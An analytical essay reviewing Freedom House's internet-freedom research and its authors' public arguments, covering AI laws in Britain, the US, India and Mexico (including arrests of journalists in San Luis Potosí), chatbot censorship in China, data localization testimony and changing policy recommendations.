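In February 2026, British authorities extended a law against creating or commissioning AI-made sexual images of people without their consent, so that it also covers AI tools. They also opened an investigation into Grok, the AI service on X, after the platform failed to remove such images, some of which depicted child abuse. Vesteinsson approves of governments acting against these images and describes no abuse of the British law.

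He does think a similar US law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, could be abused. Its removal rules took effect in May 2026. Civil society groups say it lacks safeguards against false reports, so someone could report a lawful image as an intimate one to get it taken down.

India's February 2026 rules address deception by requiring platforms and technology companies to put prominent labels on "synthetically generated" content, which Vesteinsson calls a positive step. But the same rules give platforms only 3 hours, down from 36, to remove content the authorities flag.

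The three-hour deadline is the more dangerous part, and it has little to do with AI because it covers any content the authorities flag. It gives platforms an even stronger reason than Vietnam's one-day deadline to delete lawful posts such as satire or journalism. Civil society groups fear that India's government will use the rules against independent reporting because it already censors so much online. Vesteinsson reports this concern but cites no post removed under the new deadline.

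### The arrests in San Luis Potosí

The Mexican case is the most serious of the four, and accounts of it conflict. In November 2025 the state of San Luis Potosí added three AI offenses to its penal code. Mexico's National Human Rights Commission (CNDH) asked the Supreme Court to strike them down in its *Acción de Inconstitucionalidad* (2025), which includes their text.

| Offense | Prison term |
|---|---|
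| Using AI to imitate a real person's appearance, voice or identity without consent | 1 to 3 years |
| Spreading AI-generated falsehoods to cause public alarm or disturb the peace | 2 to 5 years |
| Using AI to fake official statements or actions in order to undermine trust in institutions or endanger state security | 3 to 6 years |

Sentences can be up to 50% longer in some circumstances, for example if someone uses an imitation to damage a person's reputation. The law exempts journalism, parody and political criticism unless the circumstances prove an intent to cause the harm in question, which for the imitation offense includes harm to a person's reputation. This makes the exemption weak where journalists most need it, because a report on corruption is bound to damage the reputation of the official it accuses, and a prosecutor could present that damage as the reporter's purpose.

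CNDH argued that the offenses were too vague for people to know what they prohibited and would discourage public debate. It also said the conduct was not serious enough for criminal law. Vesteinsson's key findings describe the year's AI measures as "narrowly tailored," a description that fits this law's subject better than it fits the wording.

State police arrested Eréndira Reyes, who runs the Facebook news page San Wicho Times, and her daughter Alejandra Hermosillo on May 21, 2026. The state prosecutor's office accused them of "deliberate and illegal manipulation of the digital identity of the victim" but did not name the victim, according to *Journalists in Mexican state of San Luis Potosí jailed, indicted* (2026) by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom group. Mexico Daily Post's *Journalists in San Luis Potosí are accused of political persecution* (2026) reports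 three arrests in total within 48 hours and at least eight more warrants. CPJ could not confirm the other warrants with the authorities.

Vesteinsson says the two women were arrested "apparently because they reported on a video" in which a local gang accused the governor, Ricardo Gallardo, of corruption. Gallardo said the video was AI-generated. CPJ cites two anonymous reporters who believe the charges were retaliation for critical coverage of Gallardo's administration.

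Mexican media give a different account. The case began when Ruth González, a senator and the governor's wife, complained about an AI-generated image, according to Blanca Juárez's *Senadora Ruth González desata cacería de periodistas en SLP* (2026). The press freedom group Article 19 also treated González as the injured party. Its director asked her to explain what reparation she had obtained from the two women, according to Vanguardia's *Artículo 19 exige a Senadora aclarar reparación de daño de periodistas* (2026).

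González denies having filed a complaint. But Pulso's *Niega Ruth González haber denunciado a comunicadoras* (2026) notes that El País reported seeing a prosecutor's file that names her as the complainant.

The difference matters for judging the law, because the imitation offense was written to punish acts close to making an AI image of a senator without her consent, but the exemption should protect reporting on a corruption allegation. If the file is accurate, Vesteinsson's account of the arrests is probably wrong or incomplete. Either way, the authorities jailed two women under an AI law in a case that involved the governor or his wife.

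If the gang video was the real reason, the case also shows how such a law can strengthen the liar's dividend. Where AI imitation is a crime, a politician who falsely calls a recording fake can cast doubt on it and may also help jail the people who share it. Taiwan's requirement that experts first confirm the use of AI would make that harder.

Héctor Serrano, the state legislator the law is named after, defended it after the arrests. He said it remained valid until the Supreme Court ruled otherwise and that anyone who misused AI would be a criminal, according to Pulso's *Ley Serrano, "vigente mientras la Corte no diga lo contrario"* (2026). The women were already free by then. In early June, Mercado (2026) reported in *Segob informa liberación de periodistas de San Luis Potosí* that the federal interior ministry had announced their release.

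The state congress repealed the AI provisions at the end of July after protests and made way for public forums on a broader law, according to Vicente Juarez (2026), in *Congreso de San Luis Potosí deroga la Ley Serrano sobre inteligencia artificial*. Vesteinsson's essay, published in October, mentions neither the release nor the repeal. Both came after the coverage period ended in May, but he could have added them, since he includes an August 2026 development in Kyrgyzstan. Readers of the essay alone could easily think the law is still in force.

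### Censored models and AI agents

The 2026 edition contains much less on AI systems themselves. Vesteinsson gives one sentence to the concern that AI models can reinforce censorship by regimes like those in Russia and China, without naming a model or citing a test.

The 2025 edition cites earlier Freedom House research which found that AI rules in China and Vietnam required chatbots to follow the Communist Party line on sensitive topics. For Russia, it reports only a plan, announced with Belarus in June 2025, to develop AI based on "fundamental and traditional values." Russia and Belarus use similar language to justify blocking websites, so concern about censorship is reasonable. But the Chinese and Vietnamese rules show only what developers must do. To learn how much censorship users encounter, researchers would need to ask different models the same questions in several languages and compare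 the answers.

Vesteinsson also says that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are already transforming the internet. He wants open exchange and free expression to be protected by societies as they adapt to these agents. Hendrix and Jahangir report that Freedom House urges policymakers to put internet freedom at the center of their decisions about agents.

This is hard to disagree with, but it gives legislators little they can use, because the essay describes no case in which an agent helped or harmed anyone's freedom online. Its material on age checks suggests a risk that if websites respond to agents by making visitors prove they are human, adults could lose their anonymity, much as they do under age checks.

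## What the authors argue in op-eds, interviews and testimony

The researchers' public arguments focus less on AI than the 2023 edition might suggest. Freedom House's staff biography of Funk lists 28 selected publications from 2019 to 2024, and only one has AI in its title. Most of the others deal with surveillance, censorship, data laws or the pandemic. Her colleagues' articles and interviews have a similar balance, and outside 2023 they rarely treat AI as the main threat to internet freedom.

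### Surveillance in the United States

Several of Funk's early articles were about her own government. In June 2019 she argued in The Hill that new US visa requirements threatened privacy and free expression. The next month she wrote in WIRED about opting out of facial recognition at an airport, which "wasn't easy," according to the headline. In another WIRED article in January 2020, she linked tensions with Iran to increased social media surveillance at the border.

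One traveler's experience can show that a right to refuse is hard to use, but not how many people have the same trouble. Freedom House also has a strategic reason to look at democracies. Its *Policy Recommendations* (2023) says that leaders of less free countries often point to democracies' bad practices to justify their own.

In the headline of an April 2023 Lawfare article, Funk and Steven Feldstein called President Biden's order on commercial spyware "a needed first step." Companies sell this software to governments for breaking into phones and computers. The order barred federal agencies from operational use of products that threatened national security or that foreign governments could use to violate human rights. Freedom House wanted Congress to write the order into law so that a later president could not drop it.

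Funk was more enthusiastic that October in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool of Repression*, an interview published on Tech Policy Press (Hendrix, 2023). She called the order "huge" because it set a standard for other democracies. She also said that US trade restrictions on NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, were affecting the market, and cited reports that India's government was looking for less powerful tools because of NSO's reputation. The reports about India are weak evidence of progress, since its government would still be buying spyware from another supplier.

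### The Tiananmen question

Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson open their WIRED article *AI Chatbots Are Learning to Spout Authoritarian Propaganda* (October 4, 2023) by asking two chatbots what happened in China in 1989. ChatGPT described the army's massacre of pro-democracy protesters in Tiananmen Square. Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu, replied that it did not have "relevant information," according to the excerpt in Democracy Digest (2023).

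Freedom House's companion article *Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom's Decline* (2023) explains that chatbots such as ChatGPT could give people in censored countries an indirect route to uncensored information, so the authorities in China, Russia and Vietnam moved to close it. Chinese rules require AI systems to promote "core socialist values" and prohibit building ChatGPT into services. Funk told Voice of America that people once had similar hopes for social media, and that she expected more governments to try to control chatbots' output.

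The Tiananmen example shows that Ernie, a Chinese chatbot, withheld a well-known fact, but one answer can't show how often it did so, whether it would have answered a differently worded question, or how it handled less notorious subjects. The example also doesn't match the headline, because a refusal is censorship rather than propaganda, which would be a false or slanted answer.

Newer tests by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) cover more models: Ernie, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Arnaud Froger, who heads its investigation desk, concludes that propaganda feeds the models and that their design prevents users from getting around censorship. His conclusions support the WIRED article on both points.

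*Do language models favor their home countries?* audits four leading models, measuring how favorably each rated world leaders and whether favoritism made the model more likely to accept misinformation as true. DeepSeek favored China but also rated some Western leaders highly, which suggests that a model can lean toward its home government without following the official line on everything.

The effects reach well beyond China. DeepSeek had about 97 million monthly users in April 2025, only about 31 percent of them in China, according to *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, a comparison of Chinese and Western chatbots.

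Censorship rules may also be only part of the explanation. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) reports on a May 2026 Nature study of how state control of the media can influence language models' answers, with a focus on China. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots' output, though they expected such attempts. That finding presumably concerns covert attempts to shape what models learn, since China's rules for its own chatbots are public.

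A model trained on text dominated by state media can repeat the official line without any order from a censor. This could happen to a model built in a democracy too. Even if governments left chatbots alone, developers would still have to check their training data to prevent it.

### Why governments still use older methods

In their October 2023 interview with Hendrix, Funk and Vesteinsson explained why AI had not replaced older forms of censorship. Funk said large protests overwhelm even sophisticated automated filters, as they had in Iran. Vesteinsson said it is "a lot easier to lock up protestors" than to tell platforms how to adjust their algorithms during a crisis.

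His example was China in November 2022, when a deadly fire in Xinjiang set off protests against the zero-COVID policy. People wrote about the protests in coded language and briefly overwhelmed the censors. The censors then caught up and deleted the criticism, and the authorities cracked down harder on VPNs. But the government still had to make a rare retreat from a national policy.

This argument is probably weaker now than in 2023, because newer language models are much better at recognizing coded references. Iran's shutdowns in 2026 show that governments still use blunt methods, but they don't show whether better filters would have made the shutdowns unnecessary.

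Neither Funk nor Vesteinsson opposed automated moderation outright. Funk said it could spare human moderators from traumatic material and was necessary for detecting influence operations. Vesteinsson pointed out that harmful uses often involve ordinary products, such as AI avatars that could also present a company training video. Such products are hard to ban without losing their legitimate uses, so regulators would have to look at how customers use them.

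He also criticized Imran Khan's AI-generated video of a woman facing riot police for degrading an already volatile information environment. A year later, he and his coauthors described Khan's AI-voiced speeches from prison as a way around repression. The two judgments are compatible, because the video showed an event that never happened, while the speeches delivered Khan's own words. A rule covering all AI-generated political content would be too crude to make that distinction.

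### Censorship equipment, VPNs and age checks

By late 2025 the authors' articles had moved away from AI. Vesteinsson and Baker's article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) covers exported censorship technology and does not mention AI. It begins with Pakistan, where WhatsApp messages started to disappear in the summer of 2024. The government blamed undersea cables and VPNs, but researchers found that it had installed equipment from a Chinese firm that helps run China's censorship system. The firm reportedly also sought customers in Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and Myanmar.

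They call for more funding for the people who work against such systems. A longer version, The Ripon Forum's *As Authoritarians Invest in Online Censorship, Democracies Must Meet the Challenge*, gives two examples of this work. Russian dissidents run a project that creates many small VPNs, each with a few hundred users, so that blocking one cuts off few people. In Kenya, civil society groups sued over the 2024 internet shutdown, and a judge ordered telecom companies to keep services running during the case. Both versions disclose that Freedom House lost US funding, which is relevant because its staff are calling for more of it.

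Vesteinsson also works on VPN blocking and age checks. He told TechRadar, in *From age verification to weakening encryption* (2025), that authorities in 21 of 72 countries had tried to block VPNs or similar tools in the previous five years. After the Discord leak of identity documents, he said the danger from age checks was "already present" and urged policymakers to find options that protect both children and basic rights.

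At the launch of the 2026 edition on October 22, he described age limits on social media as the most significant live experiment in internet regulation in years. By then, policymakers in 10 of the 38 countries had proposed, passed or implemented age-assurance laws for social media or other nonpornographic content. He said the privacy and security risks fall on adults as well as children, since a platform has to check everyone to identify the children.

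According to Hendrix, Brody then presented the recommendations. She wanted governments to protect children through platform design instead of identity checks, for example with recommendation systems that don't push harmful content at them. She also called for more satellite internet so that no government could impose a total blackout. Satellites can make a blackout less complete, but the Iranian case in the same edition shows how hard it would be to rule out a total one and how dangerous using a terminal can be. Vesteinsson reports that the authorities there jammed Starlink's signals and that a man died after they violently arrested him for allegedly having a terminal.

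### Shahbaz's testimony on data localization

On September 20, 2024, Shahbaz submitted written testimony to the trade subcommittee of the House Ways and Means Committee. A year earlier, the US Trade Representative had dropped its support for the free flow of data across borders at the World Trade Organization. In *Protecting a Free and Open Internet*, Shahbaz (2024) argued that this decision could embolden authoritarian governments and further divide the internet. Funk and Brody had made a similar case in Tech Policy Press in November 2023 and March 2024.

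His main subject was data localization laws, which make companies store data about a country's residents on servers there. Local security agencies can then demand the data under local law. A company with servers and staff in the country will find it hard to refuse, and the agencies can use the data to find and prosecute critics.

In China, certain companies must store personal information locally, where security agencies can request it. These companies may also face demands to censor lawful speech or to help gather data on journalists, dissidents and persecuted minorities. Shahbaz also made a commercial argument to a trade committee, citing a 2022 US-China Business Council survey that found the restrictions "disproportionately harm" foreign businesses that rely on global infrastructure.

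Russia requires companies to collect data on their users, store it in the country and give it to agencies such as the Federal Security Service (FSB) on request. Companies that refuse to comply with the government's demands eventually have to leave. Shahbaz connects these laws to Russia's "sovereign internet" project, which would let the government cut the country off from the global internet during mass protests.

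He asked Congress to do five things:

1. Urge the Biden administration and the next one to commit the US Trade Representative to the free flow of data.
2. Work with the executive branch to keep the United States active in multilateral institutions, where its absence helps authoritarian governments promote their own model.
3. Make trade policy take account of a potential partner's human rights record, including its treatment of the internet.
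4. Continue funding internet freedom, including local civil society groups and anti-censorship tools.
5. Pass laws requiring transparency about technology products, including content moderation, recommendation and algorithmic systems, data collection and targeted advertising, and giving vetted researchers access to platform data.

The fourth request would have benefited Freedom House, which still had its State Department grant at the time.

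Shahbaz never mentions AI in his testimony, though the algorithmic systems in his fifth request would include many AI products. There is no sign of other congressional testimony on AI by him, Funk or Vesteinsson. Freedom House's *The Consolidation of Digital Authoritarianism and Looming Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announces Shahbaz as a speaker at a public online discussion of digital authoritarianism and AI in May 2024.

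Governments often defend data localization as a way to protect privacy, and they could cite Freedom House's own work in support. In its 2023 recommendations, Freedom House criticizes US surveillance law for letting agencies collect personal data without meaningful transparency or oversight, and notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. A legislator in Germany or Brazil could reasonably conclude that residents' data would be safer stored in their own country.

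Shahbaz acknowledges the privacy argument for data localization but replies that it gives a country's own security agencies more power, particularly where free expression and the rule of law are weak. His reply is convincing for China and Russia but less so for a democracy with independent courts, and he describes no such case. He also gives no example of police catching someone because a company had stored data locally. In Russia, the duty to hand over data may matter more than where the server is.

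Freedom House's alternative is to let data flow between countries with similar levels of privacy protection. This would address much of the privacy concern without forcing companies to store all their data within one government's reach. But it is also a restriction, since it could block transfers to countries with weaker laws, possibly including the United States. The disagreement is therefore about which restrictions to impose, and Shahbaz's case is strongest against rules that require local storage regardless of how well other countries protect data.

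### What they want governments to do about AI

The recommendations changed a great deal between 2023 and 2025. Freedom House's *Policy Recommendations* (2022) began by recommending strict limits on surveillance and the collection of personal data. In 2023, Freedom House gave AI and the reliability of information their own chapter, with detailed requests to US and European lawmakers. Freedom House's *Policy Recommendations* (2025) omits that chapter, and its main passage on AI is a paragraph about systems that governments build or use.

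| Subject | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of AI products | Independent audits, human rights impact assessments, and transparency about design, testing and use | Impact assessments for governments' AI, and human rights checks by companies that build public services with them |
| Automated decisions | A human alternative, an explanation and a way to appeal | No specific request |
| AI-generated content | Labels with a cryptographic signature, and money for detection tools | Watermarks, with warnings about their limits and about risks to human rights defenders |
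| Election advertising | A US ban on using AI to misrepresent candidates intentionally | No specific request |
| Surveillance | International human rights principles, plus an EU ban on facial recognition and predictive policing | The same principles, but no call for a ban |
| Personal data | Legal limits on companies' use of it for AI | The same limits, and as little data collection as possible for governments' AI |

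Freedom House doesn't explain the changes. Some of the 2023 requests were out of date because the EU had finished negotiating its AI Act and President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The new focus on governments also matches the concern about state-sponsored models in the 2025 essay. But neither reason explains why Freedom House dropped its call for people to be able to appeal automated decisions, which was still as useful as before.

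The 2025 version asks governments to assess the human rights risks of their AI systems and consult the people affected, but a government that wants a chatbot to censor criticism is unlikely to do this honestly. The request to companies is more practical, because a foreign supplier can refuse to take part in a project.

Hendrix and Jahangir write that the 2026 recommendations are mostly the same as in earlier years, but that the support for satellite internet access is new. The request to put internet freedom at the center of decisions about AI agents is much less specific than the 2023 chapter.

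### The case for lighter rules

In the issue of The Ripon Forum that carried Baker and Vesteinsson's article, another writer argues that AI needs "more freedom, not less." The writer contends that people find the truth through open debate, and that a government that regulates AI in the name of truth will end up deciding what is true. The arrests under Mexico's AI law and India's three-hour removal deadline give practical grounds for this worry.

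The authors see limits to regulation. In the George W. Bush Institute's *The Internet Expands Freedom of Expression*, Shahbaz says that "regulation is not the only answer" and that WhatsApp did more for privacy by encrypting messages for over a billion users than any government regulation had. Vesteinsson told Hendrix in 2023 that platforms have too much power over speech, but he opposed laws in Florida and Texas that limited their freedom to remove content. Freedom House also points to good uses of AI that rules should leave room for, such as finding new ways around censorship and sorting evidence of human rights abuses.

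They reply that companies won't do enough by themselves. In its October 2023 article, Freedom House notes that companies had been cutting their safety and human rights teams. It wants oversight by independent regulators, with civil society involved from the start, and its recommendations leave it to the courts to decide whether content is legal. These safeguards work only where regulators and courts are independent. Where they aren't, a new AI law may give the government another weapon, even if it is well worded.

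Another objection is that audits, impact assessments, human review and appeals would be easier for large companies to afford than for small ones, and could protect large companies from competition. Freedom House says that laws on online content should set obligations according to a company's size, but its 2023 chapter on AI includes neither such a provision nor an estimate of the costs.

Shahbaz told the Bush Institute that governments should gather evidence that a solution will work before enacting it, and should therefore start by making technology companies open their systems to researchers. This is a good way to choose among these rules. By that standard, transparency rules should come first, since they would help show whether the others are needed. They also carry less risk of censorship than a ban on AI-generated falsehoods, because they don't require an official to decide what is false.
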